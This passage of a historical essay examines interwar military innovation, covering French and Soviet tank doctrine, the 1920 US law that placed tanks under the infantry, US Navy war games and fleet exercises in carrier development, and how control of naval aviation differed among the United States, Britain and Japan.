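| French Renault R35 (infantry) | 40 | Short 37 mm gun |
| German Panzer IV | 30 | Short 75 mm gun |
| German Panzer III | 30 | 37 mm gun |
| German Panzer 38(t), Czech-built | 25 | 37 mm gun |
| German Panzer II | 15–30 | 20 mm gun |
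| German Panzer I | 13 | Two machine guns |

French tanks generally had thicker armor than German tanks, and the better ones had stronger guns. But nearly all German tanks had at least a radio receiver, while most French light tanks had no radio. According to Small Wars Journal, the French army spent only 0.15 percent of its budget on communications equipment. In most French tanks, the commander was alone in the turret and had to load and fire the gun while watching the battle, whereas the Panzer III and IV had three men in the turret.

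So French equipment was suited mainly to the battle the French expected. A tank commander has less need of a radio when a timetable fixes each stop in advance, but he needs one badly once the plan fails.

The Germans and the French also distributed their tanks differently. The Germans put nine of their ten armored divisions into larger armored formations. The French spread three armored divisions, three mechanized cavalry divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies. The French created their first armored division only after the war began, so its crews had very little time to train together.

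Porch (2000), in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, a review of Kier's book, objects that the trouble was the failure to execute the doctrine, not the doctrine itself. Some evidence supports him. According to World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*, the French and British advanced into Belgium planning to fight from prepared lines, but met the Germans while still on the move. The French army historian Gué (2019), in *L'entraînement de l'armée française pendant l'Entre-deux-guerres et la « drôle de guerre »*, reports panics and slow reactions among poorly trained units. However, he thinks training mattered less than the shortcomings in equipment, organization and doctrine. The doctrine led the French to scatter their tanks, and troops who had practiced only timed advances were likely to react slowly when the timetable broke down. Porch's distinction is therefore hard to maintain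 for the tanks, though it may hold better elsewhere.

### Soviet deep operations and their reversal

The Red Army had very few tanks before 1932. Its T-26 light tank outnumbered all other tanks built worldwide in the 1930s, according to an article that Weapons and Warfare reposted from a journal of Slavic military studies.

Soviet theorists, above all Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, had also worked out how to use so many tanks. In the First World War attackers could often break into a defended front, but the defender brought up reserves by rail before the attackers got far. Tukhachevsky and his colleagues wanted to hit the whole depth of the defense at once, an approach they called deep operations. Infantry, artillery and slow tanks would open a gap, while aircraft and long-range guns held up the enemy's reserves. Fast tanks and motorized infantry would then drive through the gap to surround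 those reserves and overrun headquarters and supplies. Fresh forces would start the next operation before the enemy recovered.

In 1932, three years before Germany had panzer divisions, the Red Army began forming mechanized corps. Weapons and Warfare notes that these were the largest armored units of their day, though they had many tanks and rather little infantry. Kipp (1989), in *Barbarossa, Soviet Covering Forces and the Initial Period of War*, writes that even the rules for defense in the 1936 field regulations relied on massed mechanized forces and frequent counterattacks.

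In June 1937 Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot. The purge of the armed forces continued until November 1938, and over about two years some 35,000 military leaders lost their posts. Khalepsky, the head of the army's tank directorate, was also executed. Deep operations was now tainted as the idea of an executed "traitor".

Meanwhile, Soviet crews got their first real experience with tanks in the Spanish Civil War, to which Stalin sent 331. At Seseña on 29 October 1936, a company attacked with 15 tanks without waiting for the Spanish infantry, who had never trained with them. The tanks shot up the village and roamed behind enemy lines, but the infantry failed to fight its way in. The company lost three tanks, and three more were damaged. Such poor cooperation was typical of the war. Only about one Soviet tank in three had a radio, and it was nearly useless on the move. In some attacks on the Jarama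 front near Madrid, Soviet tank units lost 35 to 40 percent of their tanks. The Soviet artillery specialist Kulik said that anti-tank guns could sweep tanks from the battlefield as machine guns swept away infantry, and the French High Command made the same comparison in its 1937 manual.

The war in Spain was good evidence that tanks needed infantry, artillery and working radios, but very weak evidence about deep operations, because the main Soviet-led brigade seldom had more than 60 tanks ready. In 1939 the General Staff held that Spain had not shown what tanks could do, and it wanted to keep planning for their mass use with full artillery support. That summer Georgy Zhukov used mechanized formations to defeat the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border.

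In September 1939 the Red Army moved into eastern Poland with 4,120 armored vehicles and met hardly any resistance. It lost 42 of them in combat and about ten times as many to breakdowns. In November the defense minister, Kliment Voroshilov, an old comrade of Stalin's, proposed disbanding all four of the big tank corps. Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded the brigade in Spain and now held Khalepsky's old job, supported him. Pavlov had never led a large armored formation and may have doubted the value of such units, but he also knew that Khalepsky had been executed in Stalin's purge.

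A corps that struggles to cross undefended country because its tanks break down isn't ready for deep operations. But disbanding the corps did not solve the problem, since the same tanks would break down just as often in smaller units. Spare parts, mechanics and radios would have helped more.

The reversal lasted only until Germany defeated France. The army then began to set up eight new mechanized corps. Military Review's *Iron fist of the Red Army. Mechanized buildings* lists 36,000 men and 1,031 tanks for each corps on paper, or more than 8,200 tanks in all. When Germany invaded in June 1941, about 29 percent of Soviet tanks needed factory rebuilding, and the T-26s and fast tanks had an average of only 75 to 100 engine hours left. The army lost far more tanks to breakdowns on the road than to combat.

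It is hard to say how much of this the reversal caused. The army had neglected maintenance and crew training even while it had its corps, and such rapid growth with conscript crews would have strained any force. The Soviet Union saw the potential of tanks early and bought them in huge numbers, but it never properly integrated them. The purge and the reversal then removed many of the people, and the large units, that might have corrected this. The theory survived, and *The Evolution of Soviet Tank and Mechanized Forces in the Second World War* (Boston, 2003) describes how the Red Army went on to perfect it in combat.

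Soviet tank designers kept more freedom than tank officers did. A team in Kharkov heard a veteran of the Spanish Civil War describe his experience and decided that its next tank needed thicker armor and a bigger gun than the army had requested. That tank, the T-34, set the standard for other countries' tanks early in the Second World War.

### The American law of 1920

The U.S. Congress ended the American tank force's independence with *An Act To amend an Act entitled An Act for making further* (1920), better known as the National Defense Act. Section 17 reads, "Hereafter all tank units shall form a part of the Infantry." General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, had advised Congress to keep tanks in a supporting role.

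This was a fair judgment of the tanks of 1920, whose top speed was about 6 miles an hour, but Congress made the mistake of writing it into law, where it stayed until 1950 (Steadman, 1982, *The Evolution of the Tank in the U.S. Army*). Congress did not oppose new weapons in general, since the same act gave aircraft and chemical weapons their own services, each under a general. The act also ranked most officers below colonel on one promotion list, largely by length of service, so being right about tanks did not earn an officer faster promotion.

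The Ordnance Department, which designed tanks, now had to wait for the Chief of Infantry to approve their specifications. From 1925 to 1931 it had about $60,000 a year for tanks, enough for one experimental model. The army rejected several light tanks for exceeding the 5-ton capacity of its trucks, and several medium tanks for exceeding the 15-ton limit of its bridges. Some promising officers published articles in favor of a larger role for tanks, but their superiors' disapproval made them reluctant to publish more.

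In 1928 the War Department planned a mechanized force that balanced tanks, infantry and artillery. Steadman thinks it would have put American organization well ahead of Europe's. But the Depression cut funding, infantry officers feared losing their tanks, and cavalry officers feared a rival. In 1931 the chief of staff, Douglas MacArthur, turned the experimental force into a cavalry regiment and told every branch to mechanize on its own. The law assigned tanks to the infantry, so the cavalry got around it by calling its own tanks "combat cars". Battle Order's *U.S. Medium Tank Regiment 1939 & the Fate of Interwar Tank Units* puts the planned strength of the cavalry's mechanized brigade at 112 combat cars. They were still built for cavalry work, fast and lightly armored.

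David Johnson, in *Fast Tanks and Heavy Bombers*, blames the U.S. Army's own culture and bureaucracy for its poor preparation. He argues that the infantry and cavalry controlled the tank's development, while airmen who wanted an independent air force concentrated on strategic bombing and neglected support for ground troops. He may underrate the shortage of money, since it is hard to develop doctrine with one experimental tank a year. But a small budget doesn't explain why the infantry and cavalry agreed on thin armor and weak guns despite the Ordnance Department's protests.

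In May 1940 the US Army had 28 new tanks and about 900 obsolete ones. That spring it tried out an improvised armored division in maneuvers in Louisiana, and in July, after the fall of France, it created the Armored Force. The law still did not allow a separate tank branch, but once the army's leaders wanted to get around it, they did so in a few weeks by formally making the force a service test.

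### The price of starting late

The United States gained some advantages by waiting. The Red Army had filled its depots with tanks that were worn out or outclassed by 1941, while the Americans had little to replace and could study the German victories before choosing their designs. They also had more time than France, which had eight months between the Polish campaign and the German attack, or the Soviet Union, which had a year after the French surrender. By Murray's dates, the US Army had more than two years, and by the end of that time American factories were also supplying the British with tanks.

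The effects showed in February 1943, when German armor routed American units around Kasserine Pass in Tunisia. Steadman argues that the army had no doctrine for armored forces larger than a division because it had never practiced with them in peacetime, and that its early preference for light, fast tanks left it with reliable but vulnerable ones. He also regrets that in 1943 General Lesley McNair moved most of the tanks out of the armored divisions to support infantry. This complaint is more debatable, because the German and Soviet armies also kept armored vehicles for close infantry support throughout the war. The army needed to know how many tanks to use that way, and the law of 1920 had made that hard to find out.

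The delay also did the United States little harm because Britain and the Soviet Union did most of the fighting in the meantime. An American officer who defended the infantry's control of tanks in 1935 could count on the Atlantic to protect his country, but he could not have known that Germany would still be fighting two other large powers when his army was ready.

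## War games and exercises as tests: the US Navy and the carrier

In 1920 Congress defined the role of tanks in the US Army, but it let the Navy work out how to use carriers. The Navy began doing so before it had any large carriers, first through board war games in Newport, Rhode Island, and then through exercises at sea.

A peacetime test is informative if the idea being tested can fail, if the rules are based on measurements, and if the service builds or tries something different because of the result. A demonstration staged to persuade can look the same to a spectator, but its organizers choose the conditions to lead the audience to a conclusion they have already picked.

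The Navy's trials on the retired battleship Indiana in November 1920 were fairly close to a test. According to Horwood and Price, engineers measured what explosive charges did to the ship, and aircraft dropped dummy bombs to show how many would hit. Mitchell called the trials a planned deceit and pressed for the 1921 bombing of the Ostfriesland and other German ships, which he treated more as a demonstration than a test. He had some reason to be suspicious, since a navy attached to its battleships could rig even a careful trial. But the charges were heavier than any bomb a carrier aircraft could lift, which would have made bombing look more effective.

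### From the game board to the fleet and back

At the Naval War College in Newport, student officers split into two sides, each commanding a fleet. The naval historian Norman Friedman, speaking in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), contrasts this with British games and, he suspects, Japanese ones, in which players ran through their own plan and asked what might go wrong. In Newport an opponent was trying to wreck the plan, so it could fail in ways its designers had not imagined.

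The 1923 rule book ran to 110 pages and covered gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft. Admiral Sims, the college's president until 1922, wanted the rules to match real data. According to van Tol, the faculty wrote regularly to aviators and to the Navy's new Bureau of Aeronautics to get that data.

The Navy then studied these questions at sea in its Fleet Problems, large annual exercises held from 1923 to 1940. Nofi (2010) covers all 21 in *To train the fleet for war*. In *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011) write that the college's work on aviation produced hypotheses that often framed these exercises. Results from the exercises went back into the game rules, and the General Board, the senior officers who advised on ship design, drew on both the games and the exercises.

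The design of the carrier Ranger shows how this worked and how it could go wrong. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, traces it to the games of the mid-1920s, whose rules let a carrier land one aircraft every two minutes. A carrier can't use more aircraft than it can recover before they run out of fuel:

largest number of aircraft = flying time / landing interval

With two hours of fuel, the limit is 120 / 2 = 60 aircraft, whatever the ship's size. After the Lexington and the Saratoga, the Washington treaty left the Navy 69,000 tons for carriers, enough for three ships of 23,000 tons or five of 13,800. If a larger ship could operate few additional aircraft, five small carriers were the better choice, and the General Board recommended them in September 1927.

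But Navy pilots had already cut the interval to 90 seconds by August 1926, which raised the limit to 80 and weakened the case for small ships. The Navy built only one ship to the design, the Ranger, which entered service in 1934. Tangredi (2021), in *Sizing the Carriers*, writes that she could not carry torpedo bombers at first and could not handle larger aircraft later. The Navy kept her out of the Pacific war.

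The games had a better influence on the Ranger's flight deck. Players found that bombs often knocked out a deck, and the early rules assumed that only a shipyard could repair one, so a single hit could put a carrier out of action for the whole campaign. In 1926 Lieutenant Forrest Sherman asked for a deck that the crew could mend quickly. The Ranger's designers put a light deck on top of the hangar, and all the later American carriers that fought in the war had the same design.

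### Why the first strike mattered so much

Battleships fire continuously, so each side gradually wears the other down. A carrier launches a large group of aircraft, which attack within a few minutes, and then it needs hours to recover, refuel and rearm them. Van Tol calls this pulsed striking power. He lists it among the conclusions of the Newport games, along with the need to put many aircraft in the air, strike first, and make enemy carriers the main target.

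An example with invented numbers shows how these ideas are connected. Suppose two carriers fight three. Each carrier launches 30 bombers, one bomber in ten scores a hit, and two hits disable a flight deck. If the smaller force strikes first, its 60 bombers score six hits and disable all three enemy carriers before they launch anything. If the larger force strikes first, its 90 bombers score nine hits, more than enough to disable both enemy carriers. If the two strikes pass each other in the air, neither side has a working carrier left.

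If each carrier can launch only ten bombers, the smaller force's first strike scores two hits and disables one carrier. The other side's two remaining carriers then launch 20 bombers and disable one, so the larger force is still ahead by two carriers to one. Striking first is decisive only if the strike is large enough to prevent a counterattack.

Gunfire works differently. Suppose two battleships fight three, and each ship destroys one enemy ship's worth of fighting strength in half an hour. Under Lanchester's square law, a standard model of continuous fire, the larger side wins with √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2, ships' worth of strength left. If the smaller side fires unanswered for the first five minutes, it destroys a third of a ship's worth of strength but still loses, and the larger side has about 1.8 ships' worth left. The smaller side would need 15 minutes of unanswered fire to match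 the larger side's strength.

The example leaves out defending fighters and the difficulty of finding the enemy. Finding the enemy first was a serious problem for the Americans, because their own fleet, crossing the Pacific with a slow convoy, would be hard to hide. Admiral William Pratt, a later president of the college, reported that the Japanese side in the games could usually take the initiative.

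*Carrier Evolution VI* describes a later Fleet Problem in which something like the first case happened at sea. Neither side found the other until the fifth day, when aircraft from the Lexington damaged the Saratoga's flight deck. A second attack finished her before her crew could move their aircraft to the usable end of the deck. The Lexington then sent groups of 15 and 12 aircraft against the Langley and put her deck out of action too.

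### Reeves and the Langley

Captain Joseph Reeves had been a student at the Naval War College and then head of its tactics department before he took command of the fleet's aircraft squadrons in September 1925. His command then consisted mostly of the eight aircraft on the Langley, the Navy's small experimental carrier. Reeves gave his pilots a long questionnaire, the "Thousand and One Questions", which included how many aircraft the ship could really operate. That November he told them he wanted it to operate 14, and then more.

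Landing had been the bottleneck because the crew had to lower each aircraft into the hangar on a slow elevator before the next one could land. Under Reeves, they instead pushed each aircraft forward and parked it at the front of the flight deck, behind a wire barrier that protected it if the next pilot failed to stop. Once all the aircraft had landed, the crew rolled them back to the stern for the next flight.

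In December 1925 the Navy considered it excellent to land and stow ten aircraft in 35 minutes, or three and a half minutes each. Eight months later, with the barrier, each aircraft took 90 seconds. Launching sped up even more. MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games* records that in March 1925 the Langley earned a "well done" for launching ten aircraft in 13 minutes. In 1928 it launched 35 in seven minutes, according to Mayer's *Incubate Innovation* (2019).

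Accounts disagree about how many aircraft she carried.

| Account | Before Reeves's changes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 8 | 28 (planned in August 1926) |
| Mayer | 12 | At least 42 |
| Tangredi | 24 | 48 |

The figures probably differ partly because they refer to different dates. Friedman starts with her complement in 1925, while Tangredi's 24 matches the group she had in early 1929. Mayer's 12 is the number her officers thought they could operate safely. In all three accounts, the total at least doubles.

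Many of the pilots disliked the new method and resented hearing about acceptable risks from Reeves, who was not a pilot. They were right that it was more dangerous, and fatal accidents continued for decades. Reeves accepted the danger because a carrier with eight aircraft could not do much in a war.

### Panama in 1929 and Pearl Harbor in 1932

Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, was the first to include the two big carriers. The Blue side defended the Panama Canal with the Lexington, and the Black side attacked with the Saratoga. The Langley was under repair, so one amphibious aircraft from a tender represented her 24 aircraft.

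On 25 January the Lexington met Black's battleships at close range. They would surely have sunk her in a real battle, but the umpires ruled her only damaged and limited her to 18 knots, because losing her so early would have spoiled the rest of the exercise. The umpires lifted the limit the next morning.

The Saratoga meanwhile swung wide to the south with a single cruiser. It launched 70 aircraft before dawn on 26 January, about 145 miles from Panama, and had 83 in the air by seven. They "destroyed" two sets of locks and attacked two airfields.

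The Saratoga herself did badly. Through a navigation error she met three Blue battleships instead of her own side's, and the umpires scored her as sunk. A submarine then fired four torpedoes at her from 1,200 yards. Finally, the Lexington's aircraft arrived while she was landing her own and sank her again. (The next day Blue aircraft bombed the Lexington by mistake, since the two carriers were only 12 miles apart and looked alike.)

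Advocates of carriers could cite the attack on the locks, while skeptics could cite what happened to both ships. The last attack on the Saratoga is weak evidence because it came from a carrier that should have been ruled sunk. The umpires' leniency gave the crews more practice but made the exercise a poor guide to who would have won. Still, the exercise led the Navy to organize a tactical unit around a carrier for the first time, in the 1930 maneuvers.

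In 1932 the Lexington and the Saratoga made a simulated surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Tangredi suggests that this exercise is less famous because later events made it disturbing.

The Navy learned more from these raids about attacking than about defending. After the first Fleet Problem, in 1923, the official report recommended stronger air defenses for the canal. The defenses looked weak again in 1927, the Saratoga's aircraft got past them in 1929, and in December 1941 Japanese carriers made a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. One likely reason is that the Army shared responsibility for defending the canal and Pearl Harbor, so the Navy could not order changes on its own.

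### What the games and exercises got wrong

Some of the data used in the games was bad. At the Hoover event, Friedman said that Sims had overstated the power of British guns to argue that the Washington treaty was a bad deal for the United States. Naval intelligence also knew nothing about Japan's excellent torpedoes and could only guess at the armor of foreign ships. The damage rules left out lucky hits, so no ship could blow up as the Hood did in 1941. One ordnance officer later wrote a bitter paper about how many of the assumptions were wrong.

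Other departures from the data were deliberate. The rules gave aircraft fewer limitations than real ones had, because the college wanted to know what aircraft could do in a few years. Many officers in the fleet therefore thought the games artificial, or even rigged in favor of impractical technology. This is a fair objection to treating a game as proof. But aircraft were improving so fast that rules based on current ones would have been out of date before the players held commands. The college could have answered the objection by running the same game under both sets of rules.

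The early exercises were cruder. In 1923 a single aircraft represented a whole air group when it dropped ten miniature bombs on a canal spillway, so the exercise could not show how many aircraft in a real group would have reached the target.

The most serious gap concerns several carriers working together. Van Tol finds that the Navy did little work on using larger numbers of carriers after 1931, and he knows of no Newport games on the subject in the 1930s. This puzzles him, since Reeves commanded the whole fleet in the middle of the decade. Friedman, who later went through all the surviving games of the senior course, disagrees in part. Some games, he says, involved many carriers and showed how vulnerable they were, which was a reason to keep them apart from other ships. At the same event Jon Scott Logel, a historian at the college, said that Ernest King, later the wartime head of the Navy,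 wanted to separate the carriers from the main body in a 1933 game. So van Tol probably overstates the gap. But the Navy also had to learn how carriers could combine their strikes and share fighters for defense, and it learned much of this during the war.

### Whether the games caused the change

Friedman calls the games' contribution "enormous, and perhaps decisive". The best evidence is a 1933 game in which the American fleet fought its way across the Pacific to relieve Manila. It won the battle, but most of its battleships had underwater damage and the nearest docks were thousands of miles away. The college's evaluator, Captain Van Auken, pointed out that the Japanese could go home for repairs while the American ships sank at anchor. His report reached the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, who replaced the direct advance with a step-by-step one that seized bases on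 the way.

The evidence about Reeves is weaker. He had shown no special interest in aviation before Newport, and he wrote his student thesis there on gunnery. Within months of leaving, he was trying to put many more aircraft on the Langley. The timing suggests that the games changed his mind, but Friedman concedes that nobody recorded what Reeves thought of the games.

The Navy would have had carriers anyway, because the treaty had given it two huge hulls to convert. The Japanese also built a powerful carrier striking force, and if Friedman is right about their games, they did it without anything like Newport's. Friedman makes a better case that the games influenced how long the American carriers could keep fighting. Players saw how quickly a long campaign used up aircraft and pilots, and before the war the Navy set up programs to replace them, which Japan did not do because it planned for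 one great battle.

The games' effect on the people who played them is also hard to measure. When the United States entered the war, all but one of the Navy's admirals had attended the college, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. Not all of them had come to believe in carriers, and the building program that naval leaders advocated in 1939–40 favored battleships. The college had lost most of its influence after 1934, when the Navy moved it from the Chief of Naval Operations' office to the school system.

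Historians of the wartime carrier fleet have credited other causes too. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, early accounts emphasized the scale of American shipbuilding and the quality of the later aircraft, while subsequent accounts emphasized the hard fighting of 1942. Van Tol dates the mature idea of carriers as an independent striking force to 1944. The games probably changed the war plan and led to several important features of the ships, and they made many officers who had never flown familiar with aircraft. They were one of several causes of the larger shift from battleships to carriers.

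## Who controls the new arm: naval aviation in the United States, Britain and Japan

By 1941 Britain had operated aircraft carriers for longer than any other country, but its carriers flew fewer and mostly older aircraft than American and Japanese carriers did. The usual explanation is that the Royal Navy did not control its own aircraft for most of the interwar period.

A service controls a new arm if it holds its budget, writes the requirements for its equipment and promotes its specialists. A government can split these powers, so that one service designs a ship and another designs the aircraft that have to land on it. The Japanese defense researcher Tsukamoto compares the three carrier navies on these points in *Naval Air Operation*, and much of the table is based on his account.

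| | United States | Britain, under divided control | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bought naval aircraft | The Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics | The Royal Air Force | The Navy |
| Who directed their design | The Bureau of Aeronautics | The Royal Air Force | The Naval Aviation Department |
| Who promoted the pilots | The Navy | Mostly the Royal Air Force | The Navy |
| Who could command a carrier | From 1926, only pilots and trained observers | Any suitable naval officer | Any suitable naval officer |
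| Who led naval aviation | William Moffett, for almost 12 years | Nobody comparable in the Navy | A new head about once a year |

### Moffett's bureau

Congress created the Bureau of Aeronautics in July 1921, the same month that Mitchell's bombers sank the Ostfriesland. The bureau took charge of designing, building and repairing the Navy's aircraft. But it could only make recommendations to the bureau that handled personnel about the training and posting of officers, so even the American airmen did not fully control their own careers.

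Having its own money helped the bureau with unglamorous work that carriers needed. Van Tol mentions engine starters, better engines and the arresting gear that stops an aircraft on deck. None of this would have done well if it had competed with battleships for funds every year.

Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first chief, was not a pilot. The law required the chief and at least 70 percent of the bureau's officers to be pilots or observers, so he took an observer's course and qualified in June 1922. He kept the post until he died in 1933, although naval assignments normally lasted two or three years. Tsukamoto (2016), in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, explains why this mattered. Work on a budget began more than a year before the money arrived, so even a chief with a four-year term could spend only about two of the budgets he had planned. Moffett could plan a program,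 defend it in Congress and still be there when the aircraft arrived. He also had time to build the political contacts that he used against Mitchell's campaign for a separate air force, and to shield officers such as Reeves from interference. (The same long tenure protected his enthusiasm for large airships.)

The law on carrier commands came from the same political fight. In November 1925 a presidential board under Dwight Morrow advised against a separate air force but wanted airmen to have more say within the Army and Navy. Van Tol dates the resulting law to 1925, but the US Code (2015) traces it to an act of 24 June 1926. The law required air stations and flying units to be commanded by a qualified pilot. Carriers could be commanded by either a pilot or an observer, and according to the US Code's *Historical and Revision Notes* this wording survived until 1970.

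The law was workable because it allowed observers as well as pilots. In 1926 the Navy had plenty of young pilots but hardly any senior enough to command a large ship. The observer's course let it move respected captains such as Reeves into aviation at once, while the pilots gained seniority. This was close to Rosen's idea of a promotion pathway, with a shortcut added for older officers.

Control of its own aviation did not give the US Navy a finished doctrine. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, points out that Ernest King, himself a qualified pilot, was still warning against using carriers for sustained strikes in 1939. In late 1942 American carriers were fighting singly or in loose pairs, could not reliably direct their fighters by radio, and suffered heavy losses. The Pacific Fleet did not issue common instructions that let carriers work together in any combination until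 mid-1943, more than twenty years after Congress created the Bureau of Aeronautics.

### How Britain is supposed to have lost its lead

On 1 April 1918 the British government merged the navy's air service with the army's to form the RAF. The navy gave up its pilots and about 3,000 aircraft. The Admiralty was busy with German submarines and put up little resistance, according to an American article, *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* (1994). In 1924 the government set up the Fleet Air Arm to work with the navy, but under "dual control", with the RAF in charge of designing and producing its aircraft. The navy won the Fleet Air Arm back only just before the war, with the government's decision usually dated to 1937 and the handover to 1939.

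The standard argument, which van Tol and Tsukamoto both largely accept, begins with the navy's loss of experienced officers. Those who had tried out carrier attacks in the First World War, and who might have become the British equivalents of Moffett and Reeves, went to the RAF, where promotion depended on believing in long-range bombing. An ambitious officer who stayed in the navy had little reason to fly, and no naval officer commanded even a flight (a unit of a few aircraft) in the Fleet Air Arm until 1927. When the Second World War began, many of the naval officers with flying experience were observers rather than pilots, and few were senior.

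Because the Royal Navy lacked senior airmen, it mostly wanted aircraft to find the enemy fleet and correct its battleships' gunfire. The RAF gave priority to its own bombers and fighters. Van Tol adds that it consistently opposed larger carrier air groups because the total number of aircraft was fixed, and each one for the navy meant one fewer for the RAF. As a result, British naval aircraft were clearly inferior to American and Japanese ones by the late 1930s. The historian Geoffrey Till, quoted by Tsukamoto, observes that their inferiority "paradoxically justified the low expectations" of those who had always doubted naval aviation.

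Till's observation explains how the problem could last twenty years without anyone being unusually incompetent. An admiral who judged carriers by the aircraft he saw in 1936 was right to expect little of them. To see their potential, he would have needed to ask what they could do with better aircraft. American officers could try out new ideas about carriers in the Naval War College's games, but van Tol finds nothing in the Royal Navy that served the same purpose.

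The RAF does not deserve all the blame for the aircraft, though. According to the 1994 article, the navy itself submitted no advanced designs because it did not expect to use aircraft as it later did. Defenders of the standard argument can answer that the navy asked for so little because it had lost the officers who would have asked for more. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows what those officers would have wanted if they had stayed.

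### Japan owned its aircraft but had few airmen in command

In 1919 Lieutenant Commander Takamaro Ozeki returned from Europe and urged the Japanese navy to put all authority over aviation under a single admiral. The powerful Naval Affairs Bureau refused, partly because its officers feared a separate aviation office would lead to a separate air force. The bureau agreed in April 1927, after the navy had acquired more air groups, factories and test sites than a few scattered officials could coordinate.

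Japan's new Naval Aviation Department managed equipment and training. In 1932 the navy combined its aircraft research and testing in one arsenal, close to the Yokosuka air group that tried out new tactics. Companies competed to design each new aircraft, but the losers could still help build it, which spread skills through a small industry. By the mid-1930s Japan was producing its own advanced fighters and bombers.

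The Japanese army twice suggested a single air force, around 1920 and again after Germany announced its new air force in 1935. The navy refused both times, and no civilian could overrule it because the navy minister was always a serving officer. This fits poorly with Posen's view that civilians have to push armed forces into change. Japanese naval aviation grew quickly without civilian intervention, while British civilians intervened and took the aircraft away from the navy. But they did so to improve air defense, so the decision may have helped that effort while harming naval aviation.

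Japan's department was weaker than Moffett's bureau. It had no say over operations and little over personnel, and by Tsukamoto's count its head changed eighteen times by 1945. If Japanese budgets took as long to prepare as American ones, a typical head left before he could spend any of the money he had requested.

The navy also had trouble finding pilots. It could not easily take more cadets into its academy, because it had committed itself to promoting academy graduates as far as captain and could not create enough posts for a larger intake. It therefore trained enlisted men. By 1941 about nine in ten Japanese naval pilots were noncommissioned, while Tsukamoto puts the American share of officers at about 90 percent. (The American figure is a little odd, since in 1926 Congress had required at least 30 percent of the US Navy's pilots to be enlisted men. Either the Navy fell well short of this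 or the figure comes from another date.)

Enlisted pilots could fly as well as officers but did not become admirals. When the Pacific war began, only three of the 15 main commanders in Japanese naval aviation and three of the 12 carrier captains were former pilots. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who led the attack on Pearl Harbor, was not an airman and is said to have relied on his staff for decisions about air operations.

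There were also too few pilots of any rank. Tsukamoto cites an estimate that Japan had about 3,500 naval pilots at the start of the war, compared with more than 6,000 in the US Navy and Marine Corps. To find enough pilots for the six carriers sent to Pearl Harbor, the Japanese navy took experienced men from its other carriers and instructors from its training units. It could do this once without much harm, but those instructors were supposed to train replacements.

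Yet the Japanese navy massed its carriers before anyone else did. Fighting in China had taught its officers that air attacks needed many aircraft. In April 1941 they joined all three carrier divisions into the First Air Fleet, and six carriers sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor that December. Massing the carriers was risky because an enemy who found one was likely to find them all. American aircraft wrecked four of the six in one day at Midway in June 1942. Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, attributes the American victory to better doctrine, including more attention to scouting. A typical American carrier had a squadron of 18 scout planes that could also bomb, while Japanese carriers had no scouting unit and relied on a few floatplanes from cruisers.

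It is therefore unclear how much the shortage of senior airmen hurt Japan. Tsukamoto thinks it damaged command in battle, and Nagumo's case makes this plausible. But the two American admirals who commanded the carriers at Midway were not aviators either. The American law covered captains of ships, not admirals commanding fleets. Japan's shortage of trained pilots probably did more harm than its admirals' backgrounds, since Japan could not replace its best crews once it began to lose them.

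### Kuo's objection: different waters, different carriers

Kuo argues in *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020) that the Royal Navy used carriers differently from the American and Japanese navies because it had bases near the places where it expected to fight, and because it faced land-based enemy aircraft in the North Sea, the Mediterranean and the Far East. He rejects the standard assumption that Britain was developing the American or Japanese kind of carrier force and fell behind. Most theories of innovation, he argues, treat a new weapon as if it had one proper use, which any armed force will find once it overcomes its habits, internal politics and lack of money.

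The geography supports him. The nearest large American base to Japan was in Hawaii, and the Washington treaty barred the United States from strengthening Guam. An American fleet in the western Pacific could count only on the aircraft it brought, so it made sense to pack as many as possible onto each ship. Japan held islands across the expected battle area and built bombers that could strike 650 miles from them, so its carriers were one of several ways to attack an American fleet.

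A British carrier in the Mediterranean would often be within range of enemy bombers based on land. In the 1930s the Royal Navy chose to give its new carriers armored flight decks. The weight of armor so high in the ship required smaller hangars, which held fewer aircraft. No British warship had radar when the navy made this choice, so fighters would often have had too little warning to stop an attack. It was therefore reasonable to prefer a ship that could survive bombs over one with more fighters.

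The early war record also fits Kuo's claim that the British approach worked for the first couple of years. British carrier aircraft struck at Taranto and crippled the Bismarck. Off Cape Matapan in March 1941, aircraft from the carrier Formidable damaged Italy's most modern battleship, and British guns then helped destroy three heavy cruisers, all for the loss of one aircraft. This was much as the navy had planned, with aircraft slowing the enemy so that battleships could destroy it. In 1945 British carriers hit by Japanese suicide aircraft were back in full operation within hours, unlike American carriers. By then the US Navy was building three carriers with armored flight decks of its own, according to Hone and colleagues.

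But the Royal Navy also moved toward American methods when it sent a fleet to the Pacific. It adopted American carrier tactics and often flew American aircraft, and it needed about a year to get used to them. Kuo's supporters can reasonably say that a navy in new waters needed a new way of fighting, while his opponents can say that both navies were approaching the same best design from different starting points. The evidence does not clearly favor either explanation, because by the time the two navies fought alike, they were also fighting the same enemy in the same ocean.

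Kuo's explanation fits the ships much better than the aircraft. A navy that expects to meet land-based fighters and bombers needs fast aircraft at least as much as one that expects to meet only other carriers. Conditions in the Mediterranean did not make a slow biplane the right torpedo bomber for 1940. The Swordfish succeeded at Taranto at night and against the Bismarck far from any German fighters, so these victories provide little evidence of how it would have done against fighters in daylight.

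He also rules out a shortage of money as the cause, which is hard to accept. Britain had built several carriers before anyone knew what a good design was. The Washington treaty allowed it to replace them at any age, but van Tol argues that it could not afford to. The Royal Navy therefore kept practicing with small, awkward ships and concluded from them that carriers could not do very much. The United States and Japan started later and spent most of their early money on much larger ships.

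### How much control explains

The RAF's control of naval aviation explains the Royal Navy's aircraft and its lack of senior airmen fairly well. The RAF chose the designs and had other priorities, and it had taken the navy's airmen. The delay in improvement after the navy regained control in 1939 also fits this explanation. New aircraft take years to develop and new senior officers take even longer, so the navy would still have had its old aircraft and admirals in 1941.

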